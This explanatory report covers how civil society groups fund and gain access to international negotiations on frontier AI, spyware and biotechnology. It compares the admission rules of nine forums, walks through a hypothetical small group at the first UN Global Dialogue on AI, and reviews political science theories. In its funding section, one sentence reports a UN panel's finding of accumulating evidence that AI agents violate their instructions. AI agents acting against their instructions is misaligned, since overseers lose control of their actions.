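# Civil society participation in international governance of frontier AI, surveillance and biotechnology

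## What civil society groups do in international technology governance, and who pays for it

Civil society groups are organised groups from outside government and business, such as advocacy organisations, research institutes, professional bodies and community organisations. They take part in the talks where governments set international rules and norms for new technologies, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), surveillance technology (particularly spyware) and biotechnology. They cannot sign treaties and in most forums cannot vote on them, so they mainly supply governments with information, arguments and proposed wording.

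Definitions of civil society differ on whether to include academics. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique, in *AI Governance* (2025), includes them, along with trade unions, social movements and whistleblowers. The participants in NETmundial+10 (2024), a conference on internet governance in São Paulo, listed academia separately from civil society, companies, governments and the "technical community" of engineers. The definition affects both the count of civil society participants and any account of who funds them, since universities usually pay the salaries of academics who attend international meetings, while advocacy groups have to raise their own money.

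### Hearing outsiders and deciding with them

A multistakeholder process is an international process in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part, though rarely with equal powers. Often governments consult the other participants and then decide among themselves, but the term also covers processes in which the others share in the decision, such as some technical standards bodies where non-governmental organisations can vote. The NETmundial+10 participants wanted all parties to share in decisions "on a genuinely equal footing", and they wrote guidelines partly to expose processes that are multistakeholder only in name.

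Civil society groups usually take part in AI governance through consultation. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the main intergovernmental initiatives up to mid-2025 and found that governments controlled the agenda, the final text and the implementation. More than 2,000 delegates attended the first summit on military AI in The Hague, but the Dutch government had already prepared and negotiated the closing commitment. Outsiders sometimes write the first draft. A group that included people from industry, trade unions, civil society and universities drafted the input for the AI recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and government committees then reworked and adopted it. Natorski relied on official documents, observation and a few interviews, which are good evidence of who formally made the decisions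 but weaker evidence of whose ideas influenced them.

A channel is any route by which outsiders' input reaches governments, such as a seat, a speaking slot, a written submission, an expert group, a side event or a published investigation. Participants in Renaissance Numérique's workshops said that the room for input follows a rough U-shape over the course of a decision. While an issue is still taking form, groups can hold events, issue joint statements and seek press coverage. When an institution comes to approve the decision, they have little left beyond private meetings or the occasional vote. Their options widen again once there are results to criticise. The participants based this on experience rather than measurement, and they thought it fitted national legislation better than standard-setting, where the agenda often takes shape in private.

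A group with funding may still be shut out of a negotiation, or be admitted and then ignored, or be heard politely without any change to the text. CircleID, a website on internet policy, described consultations at which non-state speakers get two minutes each, one after another. According to Renaissance Numérique, officials rarely tell contributors to written consultations how they used the input. At a conference session reported by Digital Watch, Valeria Betancourt asked for feedback mechanisms that would provide this information.

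### Why the rules need to be international, and what governments do not know

Companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, and people everywhere use them, so most governments have little control over the developers through national law alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Private firms hold much of the missing knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers keep a good deal of information about their products to themselves. They also carry out many of the safety assessments, according to United Nations in India's *AI explained*. Waiting for better evidence is risky because the models may have changed by the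 time it arrives.

Diplomats use the term "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" to cover spyware, traded software flaws and hacking for hire. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, put the spyware market at more than 500 entities in over 40 countries, with brokers and resellers arranging deals that regional export controls would otherwise have stopped. Little is publicly known about these middlemen. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* relied heavily on anonymous interviews and describes the lack of shared knowledge as a significant hurdle for the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to set norms for the trade. Yet only governments can buy the most intrusive spyware, according to *Europe* (2026), a press release from Amnesty International USA. Each government presumably knows what it has bought itself but has little reason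 to tell the others.

Synthetic biology, the design or redesign of organisms and biological parts, depends on firms that manufacture DNA to order. These firms can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a customer turned away by one firm can try another in a country with laxer practice. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) therefore argues that imperfect safeguards reduce risk when they are "broadly and consistently adopted". The science also advances faster than diplomacy. Mirror life, a hypothetical organism made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, might escape natural defences, and researchers at United Nations University want international safeguards in place well before anyone can make it. Governments depend on the scientists closest to the work because there has been no outbreak of mirror life to learn from.

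### What outsiders contribute

In international technology governance, civil society groups mainly contribute evidence of harm, technical expertise, draft wording, public records of negotiations, and the views of affected people.

Spyware is the clearest case of civil society groups producing evidence that governments would not have volunteered. In August 2026 twelve people in Serbia contacted the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, after receiving warnings that spyware had targeted their phones. The foundation's analysts examined devices, and two larger laboratories checked their findings. One was the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which counts as civil society only if the term includes academics. The lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirmed that Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group, had infected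 a student protester's iPhone through a flaw that required no tap from the owner. Forensic work of this kind can establish that a phone was infected without establishing who ordered the infection.

Technical experts can put a subject on the agenda. Scientists, mostly academics, raised the alarm about mirror life. Some of them wrote in Think Global Health that they and a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, were arranging international meetings, beginning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), a US think tank, then brought scientists and policy specialists together because agreement among scientists had not yet produced commitments from governments.

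Influence on draft wording is harder to trace. When diplomats circulated a first draft of the plan for the UN's AI panel in March 2025, academics at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sent comments, published as *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). They proposed that working groups report twice a year and also publish ad hoc reports on timely topics. The panel now plans thematic briefs between its annual reports, but it is unclear whether the Oxford comments made a difference. The diplomats' draft had already called for "timely and responsive outputs", and others may well have had the same idea. Finding out would require following the proposal through successive drafts, a method called process tracing. In biotechnology, some of the drafting concerns industry standards. Peresson (2025), in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, reported that IBBIS, an independent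 biosecurity initiative, was writing guidance to supplement an international DNA synthesis standard, which gives few details on how to screen orders.

Public records of meetings matter most to people who were not in the room, including officials from countries that could not send anyone. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, published by the US nonprofit NTI, describes the August 2026 talks under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It reports that delegates moved into smaller groups to look for compromises, made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, and stayed far apart on controls over transfers of biological materials. NTI takes part in the process and wants it to succeed, so its account is not a neutral record.

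A citizens' panel on AI, held during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, shows one way to collect the views of affected people. The organisers chose 60 people at random from 16,000 invitations across Belgium. Over three weekends in 2024, the panel wrote nine messages on topics including jobs, monopolies and the environment. A random draw cannot reach dissidents in exile, so advocacy groups usually bring their testimony. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Defending Democratic Norms in Global Tech Governance* summarises a 2024 workshop whose participants said that delegations negotiating the UN cybercrime convention leaned towards prosecutors. They thought first-hand accounts from people at risk could influence such talks. These were practitioners' judgements, which the workshop did not test.

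### Who pays

Most of this work earns no money, so groups fund it through government aid, foundations, companies, members' fees and travel funds that the forums themselves run.

Foreign ministries and aid agencies give grants to groups abroad, often through intermediaries such as the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress has long financed. These grants reach countries where local donors are scarce, but recipients risk losing funding when donor governments change policy, as several did in 2025. Foreign money can also damage a group's standing at home. Participants in Renaissance Numérique's workshops mentioned a proposal in Bulgaria to ban organisations that take it. Public money makes up a larger share of available funding in Europe than in the United States, but many groups find the European Commission's grants too small and too burdensome to administer.

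Foundations are the other large source of money, though in Europe few of them work in this field. Some pool their money, as 18 funders do through the European AI & Society Fund, according to its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that it distributed €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals. The fund's *Grantee Database* lists two-year grants of €120,000 each, from January 2026, to European Digital Rights and the Centre for Democracy & Technology's European office, two of the better-known groups working on EU technology law. Each grant provides €60,000 a year, perhaps enough for one member of staff, and €2.4 million would pay for twenty grants of that size.

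Companies also fund civil society groups. Renaissance Numérique examined a Stanford database of 130 non-commercial organisations working on "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical" AI, and found Google, Microsoft and IBM among the most common funders. A group that comments on rules for its own donor has a clear conflict of interest. EU law already bars organisations that depend on online platforms from acting as "trusted flaggers", whose reports of illegal content the platforms must handle first.

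Foundation money raises a subtler version of the same worry, because donors help to choose which risks get an advocate. Renaissance Numérique complains that Silicon Valley billionaires have financed groups that draw attention to "exploratory, prospective risks" and away from problems for which there is already evidence, such as discrimination. That contrast is harder to defend since July 2026, when the UN's AI panel warned of possible catastrophic outcomes and reported accumulating evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. The worry about donors' influence still applies to all of them, including those who pay for work on discrimination.

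Membership fees are the most independent source of funding, but mainly trade unions, professional societies and consumer bodies can collect them. Groups that speak for poor or persecuted people seldom can. Governments usually finance travel funds through voluntary contributions. These funds cover flights and hotels for selected participants, often from poorer countries, but not the work of reading drafts before a meeting.

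### Short grants and long negotiations

The terms of a grant can matter as much as its size. Core funding can be spent on any of an organisation's costs, including staff and rent, while a project grant is tied to one piece of work for a fixed period. Renaissance Numérique found that core funding is relatively rare. The Ford Foundation gave the European AI & Society Fund $450,000 in core support for June 2025 to May 2028. A few funders offer something like core funding. Civitates (2026), a pooled fund of European foundations, commits itself to "multi-year, flexible partnerships". A more restrictive example comes from outside this field. A list of funding calls from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, includes an award of up to $20,000 that recipients may not spend on core salaries or general overhead.

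Negotiations follow a different timetable from most grants. The working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention has a four-year process and will send its recommendations to a conference in 2027. An organisation that began with a two-year grant would have to win a second one halfway through, with no agreed text to show for the first. It could promise a donor a report or a side event, but not a result, which governments control and may postpone. Much of the useful work also happens between sessions, when there is no event to put in a budget. Organisations read drafts, brief small delegations and keep in touch with the officials who will attend the next session.

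The value of keeping the same people involved in a forum is easy to overlook in a grant application. In standards bodies, newcomers need time to build a reputation before others take them seriously, and the participants in the National Endowment for Democracy workshop said that groups unfamiliar with the formal and informal rules struggle even once they are "in the room". If a grant ends and the only employee who knows those rules leaves, the organisation may keep its accreditation (the forum's permission to attend) but be unable to make much use of it. The participants also said that only a few groups could attend consistently, and that the time and travel were hard to fit into "program-specific funding cycles".

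Lack of money also keeps groups from starting work on AI. In a survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, about a third of respondents said they would like to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, but only 17 percent said their organisations were trying to. Respondents cited a lack of funds and of skilled staff among the main obstacles, and a group without funds cannot hire specialists. Civitates' *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* proposes that the EU include long-term, flexible money for civil society in its next multi-year budget and give groups some of the fees and fines it collects from online platforms. Groups would then depend less on a small circle of foundations, but more of their money would come from the institutions they are trying to influence.

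## What the rules of each forum allow outsiders to do

An organisation that can afford to attend a negotiation still needs permission to enter. Governments set the terms in resolutions, rules of procedure and invitation letters, and these terms differ a good deal between forums. In some forums, outsiders can suggest wording for a decision and sit in while diplomats debate it, while in others they read out a statement and leave. None of the nine forums compared here gives civil society a vote on the final text.

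### Getting in

The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026, have never had standing rules of procedure. Each host government draws up its own guest list and programme, so a group that attended one summit has no claim to a place at the next. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, launched a project called MAP-AI with a university centre in Delhi to help outsiders make use of the Indian summit. A month after the summit, MAP-AI presented its case at the UN in its *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026).

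Britain and France run the Pall Mall Process, the talks on commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. In the code of practice, the governments behind the process describe it as a "multi-stakeholder initiative" for states, international organisations, industry, academia and civil society. The code has no rules on who may attend or speak, and it lists only states and international organisations as supporters.

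The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, has a more permanent arrangement, an advisory network of people from civil society, universities and companies. They serve for a fixed term and do not have to reapply for every meeting. They send the governments written advice and can normally comment on draft statements. Their advice goes only to the coalition's governments, which no longer include the United States, as the Freedom Online Coalition (2026) announced in February.

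Treaties usually have written rules on observers. Those of the Convention on Biological Diversity are generous. Under Article 23, any qualified body that tells the secretariat it wants to attend may send observers, unless at least a third of the parties present object. The Biological Weapons Convention offers less, but the rules of procedure of its review conferences allow non-governmental organisations to attend public meetings and request the official documents.

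### How one government can keep an organisation out

UN negotiations often use a no-objection procedure, which admits an outside organisation only if no government objects. In resolution 75/282, the General Assembly chose this procedure for the committee that wrote the UN cybercrime convention.

1. Organisations that already hold consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council register directly and skip the remaining steps.
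2. Other organisations, including universities and companies, apply to the secretariat by a deadline.
3. The chair draws up a list of applicants, with an eye to geographical balance and gender parity.
4. The chair sends the list to all member states, which have a set period in which to object.
5. If no government objects to an organisation, it may attend. If one does, the name normally comes off the list.

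In the cybercrime talks, the committee made the final decision on which organisations could attend, so governments could in principle have reinstated one after an objection. Doing so would have taken negotiating time, which few delegations want to use on another organisation's accreditation. Objecting takes much less effort. In many UN processes, a government doesn't have to give its reasons, so the organisation may never learn why it was objected to.

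An organisation can avoid the procedure by obtaining consultative status, but this is slow. A committee of 19 governments examines the applications, and any member can delay a decision by asking the applicant another question. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, applied in 2007 and obtained the status in December 2022.

Consensus rules also give a single government leverage over outsiders' access. In UN practice, consensus means that no government formally objects, and the rules on outsiders are among the first things a new negotiating body has to agree on. A government that dislikes observers can withhold its agreement, leaving the others to choose between narrower access and a stalled process. A UN working group on security in cyberspace, which started in 2021, agreed on its rules for outsiders only in April 2022. The compromise included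 a no-objection procedure. Within months, Russia had used it to block more than two dozen organisations, and Ukraine had blocked several Russian ones.

A forum can set different thresholds for excluding an organisation and for blocking a text. In the cybercrime committee, a single government's objection could exclude an observer, but blocking a treaty article took more than a third of those voting, because governments could adopt articles by a two-thirds majority once attempts at consensus had failed. The parties to the biodiversity convention have never agreed what majority they need for decisions of substance, so that rule has been in square brackets, which mark unagreed wording, since 1994. In practice, one party can hold up a decision there, but removing an observer takes a third of the parties present.

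The founding text of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025, resolution 79/325), opens the Dialogue to "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" and gives governments no right to object to participants or exclude them. It does not define "relevant", so in practice the organisers decided whom to admit.

### Half an hour a day

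Forums can admit outsiders but let them do very little. In 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement but left one annex for further negotiation, on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that come from studying them. The Brussels Times' *Civil society must be inside the room for the WHO Pandemic Agreement* reports that during those talks outsiders had thirty minutes a day for formal statements, enough for ten speakers at three minutes each, and then had to leave. The article is advocacy, which the newspaper labelled "Promoted", and its signatories, Guilherme Faviero and Nina Schwalbe, run health policy organisations that wanted more access. But they are well placed to know how long the slot lasted. They contrast it with practice at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where observers attend sessions and may join some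 informal discussions if they respect confidentiality.

Non-governmental groups at meetings on biological weapons usually speak in an informal session, for which the chair suspends the formal one. Much of their other contact with delegates happens during the lunch break. For the treaty's working group in February 2026, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event on industry and AI between the morning and afternoon sittings. The US State Department organised it, so the industry experts on the panel reached the delegates as guests of a government. Government sponsorship gives outsiders another way to reach delegates, but it is open mainly to people whose views a government likes.

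Observers at biodiversity meetings are more involved in the drafting. They speak after governments, at the chair's invitation, and may suggest wording, but it enters the draft only if a party supports it. They can often attend contact groups, which are smaller meetings where delegates work through disputed passages. The final bargaining tends to happen in even smaller groups, without observers present.

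Outsiders can also lose some access after talks begin. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, accepted civil society groups and academics as observers on the committee that wrote its AI convention. In January 2023 the committee moved the drafting to a group limited to states that might join the treaty. Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the change because it did not want to show its negotiating positions to outsiders. The observers could still attend the plenary and comment on drafts there, but not the meetings where states worked out the wording.

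In the table, "closed talks" are the meetings where governments negotiate wording. If a forum has no written rule, the entry describes its usual practice.

| Forum | Who may enter | Speak | Submit text | See drafts | Stay for closed talks | Vote | Who can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Registered people with proof of affiliation | Briefly, after signing up | Yes, through a public portal | Draft programme; no negotiated text in 2026 | No seat in the consultations planned by the 2027 co-chairs | No votes | The organisers |
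| AI summits | The host's guests | If the host offers a slot | Depends on the host | No right to | No | No | The host government |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Accepted observers | In plenary | Written comments | Yes | No, from January 2023 | No | The committee of states |
| Pall Mall Process | The organisers' guests | At meetings and consultations | When consulted | No right to | No right to | No | Britain and France |
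| UN cybercrime treaty talks | Groups with UN consultative status; others if nobody objects | When time allows | Yes | Yes | No | No | Any one government, unless the committee overrules it |
| Freedom Online Coalition's advisory network | Selected members | As advisers | Written advice | Normally | No right to | No | The coalition, when it selects members |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Registered groups, at public meetings | In an informal session | Outside the official papers | Official documents | No | No | The parties, by closing a meeting |
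| Convention on Biological Diversity | Any qualified body that notifies the secretariat | After governments | Yes, but a party must take it up | Yes | Often, except in the smallest groups | No | A third of the parties present |
| WHO pandemic agreement talks | Stakeholders that member states recognise | In a daily half-hour | Statements | Only published versions | No | No | Member states |

### A small organisation at the first UN AI dialogue

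The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Suppose a digital rights group in Nairobi with four employees wanted to take part. The deadlines and paperwork in this hypothetical example are real.

The UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance at a short meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly had created the Dialogue. Registration for civil society closed eight days before the meeting. The organisers chose non-governmental speakers from those who had asked to speak when they registered. The plan for the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025) gave each of them three minutes, with an automatic microphone cut-off.

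Written input was easier. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the group had until 30 April 2026 to use an online portal, which was open to individuals as well as organisations. One question on the form was what outcomes would make the Dialogue a success. The UN later published the submissions. The portal received 1,532, so a short answer from Nairobi would have had a lot of competition for the organisers' attention. If the group had no time to fill in the form, it could have joined a coalition's submission. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) submitted one for organisations including Paradigm Initiative and the Media Foundation for West Africa, and asked for an agenda grounded in international law and closer ties with the UN's human rights office. Signing a joint text takes little time, but a small group's own concerns may be edited out.

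The group could also have gone to its own government. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for advocacy groups, recommends briefing national delegations, which take part through their countries' UN missions. A Nairobi group would brief the Kenyan mission, and a sympathetic diplomat there could raise a point in meetings the group could not attend. The guide rates the Dialogue as "partly open", the middle of three grades.

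The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, ready by spring, proposed letting stakeholders "follow" the segment for ministers and heads of delegation. It also proposed that a government and a stakeholder jointly chair each of the four thematic sessions, with remarks from the floor by people who had signed up in advance.

The chairs' job was worth having because they would help to prepare the agenda as well as moderate, according to *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit* from CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. The United Nations wanted a "senior representative or equivalent" from stakeholders who applied, and extended the deadline to 28 May. The director of a four-person group might have qualified by title, but would have been competing with the heads of much larger organisations and companies.

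The United Nations (2026) sent stakeholders its formal invitation on 20 May and kept registration open until 25 June. Applicants had to upload a copy of their passport or identity card and a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of their organisation or of the relevant department. The director of a very small group may therefore have had to nominate herself. The organisers reviewed every request, but the registration page gave no criteria for approval beyond these documents. Independent researchers and most whistleblowers could not attend unless an organisation would nominate them, though CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* pointed out that they could watch online.

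Outside groups also had to get to Geneva. The General Assembly had encouraged governments, companies and foundations to pay for travel from developing countries, but did not oblige them to. The UN lists the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry as contributors. Some participants also needed visas. Kenyan citizens, for example, need one to enter Switzerland, and the consulates of Europe's Schengen countries normally have fifteen days to decide on an application. Registration closed eleven days before the Dialogue opened. A group that waited until the last week for its confirmation, or for news of a travel grant, might have been registered but unable to get visas in time.

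A badge did not include speaking time either. People who wanted to speak registered on a separate page of the United Nations website. Richardson, who attended for the G20 Interfaith Forum, recalls in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1* that government statements took up hours on both days. Each government had three minutes before the sound was cut off. The speakers' list was still unfinished at the end of the first day, and in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second afternoon, the co-chairs resume where they had stopped.

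The human rights session on the second morning gave outsiders a better chance to speak. Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub, an African law and technology organisation, chaired it with Spain's digital minister. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* session shows eleven speakers in the closing round of remarks from the floor: two from governments, five from non-governmental organisations and four from UN or other intergovernmental bodies. The chairs mixed the three groups, so a network of media organisations spoke between Brazil and South Korea. South Korea's ambassador and the UN refugee agency's speaker both ran out of time before finishing.

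In three minutes, a speaker can make a few demands but hardly argue for them. The digital rights organisation Access Now wrote its *Oral Statement* (2026) for the same session. The statement makes four points in a little over 300 words, which takes about three minutes at the pace the UN recommends to help its interpreters. One point is a call for binding rules on surveillance technology, but the statement has no room to describe what they should contain.

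Bonyo also told the session that an AI worker who had been due to attend could not get a visa. Five civil society coalitions later asked for visa help, among other things, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the secretariat to confirm speakers explicitly and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. They also asked for a way to contribute for people who had come to Geneva but never got the floor. The requests about speaking suggest that the speakers' lists had been less orderly than the programme.

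The co-chairs then wrote a summary of the Dialogue, which the UN describes as their own observations. The second Dialogue, in 2027, will be less open when governments try to reach agreement. Under resolution 79/325, its co-chairs will hold "intergovernmental consultations" to find common understandings on priorities for AI governance. They must take stakeholders' contributions into account, but the consultations are for governments. The Nairobi group could send a paper but would have no right to attend the diplomats' discussion of it.

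### The case for closed rooms, and the replies

Governments defend closed negotiations mainly by arguing that they let delegates speak candidly. A delegate may hint that her country could accept one paragraph in exchange for another, then need to withdraw the offer. If an observer publishes it, ministries and lobbies at home can block the compromise before anyone has replied. The American request in the Council of Europe talks, as Euractiv described it, seems to have reflected a similar concern.

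Faviero and Schwalbe concede in The Brussels Times that some parts of a negotiation need to be private, but they object that WHO's member states closed practically every official session. Confidentiality rules like those at the World Intellectual Property Organization partly address this by letting observers listen but not report who offered what. These rules work best with organisations that expect to return and could lose their access. A group that wants the whole treaty to fail has less reason to follow them.

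Some governments in the pandemic talks argued that excluding stakeholders protected the integrity of the negotiations. Faviero and Schwalbe reply that exclusion does not leave everyone equally uninformed, because pharmaceutical companies can learn what is happening through their ties to certain member states. The article includes no example of a particular leak, but the claim is plausible because governments consult their own industries before taking positions and choose who sits on their delegations. Excluding the groups with the fewest contacts is therefore a poor first step if the aim is to protect negotiators from lobbying.

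Security is a stronger reason for excluding outsiders in some forums than in others. Delegates could help an attacker by publicly discussing gaps in a country's defences against disease or the hacking tools its police use. But that risk justifies closing the meeting only for certain items, and outsiders sometimes hold the sensitive information themselves, as the SHARE Foundation and the Citizen Lab did with the infected phones in Serbia. The states in the Pall Mall Process acknowledge this in their code, where they undertake to look for ways to share information about the spyware market with academia and civil society.

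The remaining argument for excluding outsiders is that governments will have to carry out a treaty, pay for it and defend it in parliament, whereas an advocacy group answers to its board, members and donors. This is a good reason to deny outsiders a vote but a much weaker reason to stop them from listening, and the groups in the pandemic talks were asking only to sit in the room. Faviero and Schwalbe add that civil society organisations will later have to campaign for countries to join the agreement, and that they can hardly defend a process they never saw. Accountability to parliament also does little for people whose own government is spying on them, and advocacy groups often speak for those people in talks on surveillance.

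The UN says it deliberately kept negotiation out of the AI Dialogue so that every country could take part without the constraints of formal bargaining. This probably helps outsiders too, because governments have little to lose from sharing a speakers' list with them when nobody has to agree on a text. Governments sometimes also give outsiders access when more is at stake. Parties to the biodiversity convention let observers follow much of the drafting, even though the resulting decisions matter to industries and farmers.

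Outsiders can be guaranteed three minutes to speak and still not know whether anyone listened. The UN's own FAQ sets a higher standard, under which inclusion means a real chance to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the organisers' account of a meeting in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, reports that participants found it hard to tell how outsiders' input affects results and called for more transparency and clearer selection criteria. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) credit the co-chairs with asking outsiders how the Dialogue should work, but find it unclear how far the co-chairs will use the answers. They want formal pathways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities. Resolution 79/325 does not require the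 co-chairs to report which suggestions they took up.

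## Why governments admit civil society, and how the theories have been tested

Governments write the admission rules, so they could exclude outsiders altogether. Political scientists have proposed several reasons why they often don't. Governments may need information, face pressure from abroad, defer to experts on a subject they don't understand, or hope the public will accept a decision more readily if outsiders took part in it. Studies of these ideas usually count research institutes as civil society, and some also count business associations.

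### Information in exchange for access

The explanation in *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) comes from research on lobbying in America and Europe. Officials have to choose between proposals without knowing what each one would do or who would object to it. Outside groups often do know, because they work on little else, but they have no say unless officials let them in. So officials grant them access, and in return the groups supply expertise, the views of the people affected and reports of broken rules, usually free of charge.

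Both sides know the information is selective, because advocacy groups pass on findings that help their cause. Officials can screen groups through accreditation and check some of their claims, but checking everything would use up much of what they saved by relying on the groups. They therefore accept some bias, and the groups' influence is the difference between the decision officials reach and the one they would have made alone.

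On this theory, a group that loses its funding will lose access because it has less to offer. The effect might take a year or two to appear, because officials remember who was useful. They would still need the information the group provided and would look for it elsewhere, which in AI probably means from companies. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, observes that the experts who take part often work for the major suppliers of AI or have ties to them.

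### Allies abroad and communities of experts

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a different route, which they called the boomerang pattern. When a government ignores or represses a group in its own country, the group sends its evidence to allies abroad. The allies publicise the case and lobby their own governments and international organisations, which then put pressure on the first government. The Serbian spyware case resembles the first half of this pattern, because a laboratory in Toronto confirmed what a local foundation had found.

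This theory is more about influence than admission, but it does suggest why some governments want activists admitted. A diplomat criticising a country can use testimony from that country's own citizens. The theory also suggests why the criticised government would use a no-objection procedure to keep those activists out.

Keck and Sikkink thought that success depended on "the strength and density of the network", so the damage from a funding cut would depend on which organisations lost money. The local group supplies evidence and its foreign ally takes it to an audience, which would receive nothing new if either closed. A cut that closed one well-connected laboratory could therefore do more harm than a larger cut spread thinly across many organisations.

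Peter Haas, who edited a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization* on epistemic communities, used the term for networks of professionals with recognised expertise who agree on what causes a problem, what counts as evidence and roughly what policy should achieve. Governments may not know their own interests on a new and technical subject, and the experts' shared account helps to define those interests. The scientists who warned about mirror life come close to Haas's description.

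In Haas's theory, experts depend on a reputation for impartiality, whereas Tallberg and colleagues expect officials to treat outside groups as biased but still find them useful. The two theories also imply different effects from funding cuts. Expert communities should survive cuts to advocacy budgets fairly well, because universities keep paying their members' salaries. They would suffer more if governments cut research grants, or if nobody funded the meetings where scientists work out what they agree on.

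### Admission as a source of legitimacy

Governments may also admit outsiders to make an international decision look more legitimate, meaning that people accept the decision-makers' right to make it. Few citizens can follow a treaty negotiation, and fewer can vote on it, but they may be more willing to accept the outcome if groups they trust were present. Some officials may sincerely believe that participation is right, while others may just want to avoid the criticism that closed meetings attract.

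A government that wants legitimacy has a reason to replace some of the money that groups lose, for instance by contributing to a travel fund. But it needs only enough groups to make the meeting look open, and it has no particular reason to pay for its most persistent critics. It may not need to pay at all if the public doesn't notice that groups have stopped attending.

### The critics' case

Critics who worry about co-optation think governments gain more from the bargain than civil society does. A group that has won a place may soften its criticism to keep it, while its attendance lets governments say they consulted civil society. The hope of being invited back helps to keep observers discreet, but it could also keep them quiet about a bad text. Natorski describes AI diplomacy as developing "in the shadow of the state's hierarchical authority", meaning that others take part but governments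 can always decide alone.

Co-optation is hard to detect from outside because a group that has dropped its most ambitious demands will get more of what it still asks for, and so will look more influential. Losing a government grant might give such a group more freedom, provided it can afford to carry on.

Other critics doubt that the groups deserve their place. In *Civil society in global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Betzold (2012) examined the two usual arguments for involving non-governmental organisations, that they supply information and legitimacy. They pointed out that many of these organisations lack democratic legitimacy themselves, and that weak environmental agreements often result from a lack of political will, which more information does not fix.

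The point about political will applies unevenly to new technologies. Most governments lack the expertise to assess frontier AI models, so outside information could change what they decide. But a government that buys spyware already knows it is doing so. Published evidence may still embarrass it or alert its neighbours, but that works through pressure, as Keck and Sikkink would expect.

Representation matters most when a group claims to speak for other people. A group that tells diplomats what African workers or disabled people want from AI should be able to explain how it knows. By contrast, forensic evidence that a phone was infected can be sound no matter whom the laboratory represents. An unrepresentative group can still mislead governments, but it cannot outvote them, because none of the forums compared earlier gives outsiders a vote.

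Some evidence suggests that organised groups broadly share the general public's views about AI. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) used responses to the consultation on the EU's AI Act to compare what companies and other non-state actors wanted. Like the public, the respondents were on the whole concerned about the risks of AI and fairly supportive of regulation. They disagreed about how to balance innovation against protection, and the gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with a more developed AI industry. However, the respondents had chosen to take part, and organisations with better ways of reaching officials may not have responded.

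A third complaint is that well-funded organisations, many of them from rich countries, dominate the meetings. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that American interest groups had an upper-class bias. Tallberg and colleagues cite research that found a similar bias at the World Trade Organization and in the UN talks on climate and biodiversity, where better-resourced groups were over-represented. A general fall in funding would probably make this worse, because larger organisations tend to have reserves and several donors, while groups in poorer countries often depend on a few foreign grants.

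### Which international organisations opened up

Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, tested several of these ideas on the written rules of international organisations from 1950 to 2010. They chose 50 organisations at random from a list of 182, within categories of subject and region, so that the sample included the International Coffee Organization as well as the UN. Access can vary a good deal within one organisation, so they coded 298 separate bodies, such as councils, committees and secretariats.

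They scored each arrangement for outsiders from 0 to 4 for depth, which ranged from no involvement, through watching a meeting, to a right to vote or bring a legal complaint. They also scored it from 0 to 4 for how wide a range of outsiders could use it. They added the two scores and weighted the total so that a permanent right counted for more than an occasional invitation, and a right in a treaty counted for more than one that officials had granted and could withdraw. A body with several arrangements received the average of their scores. The UN's Economic and Social Council scored 2.4 in 2010, three times the mean for the sample.

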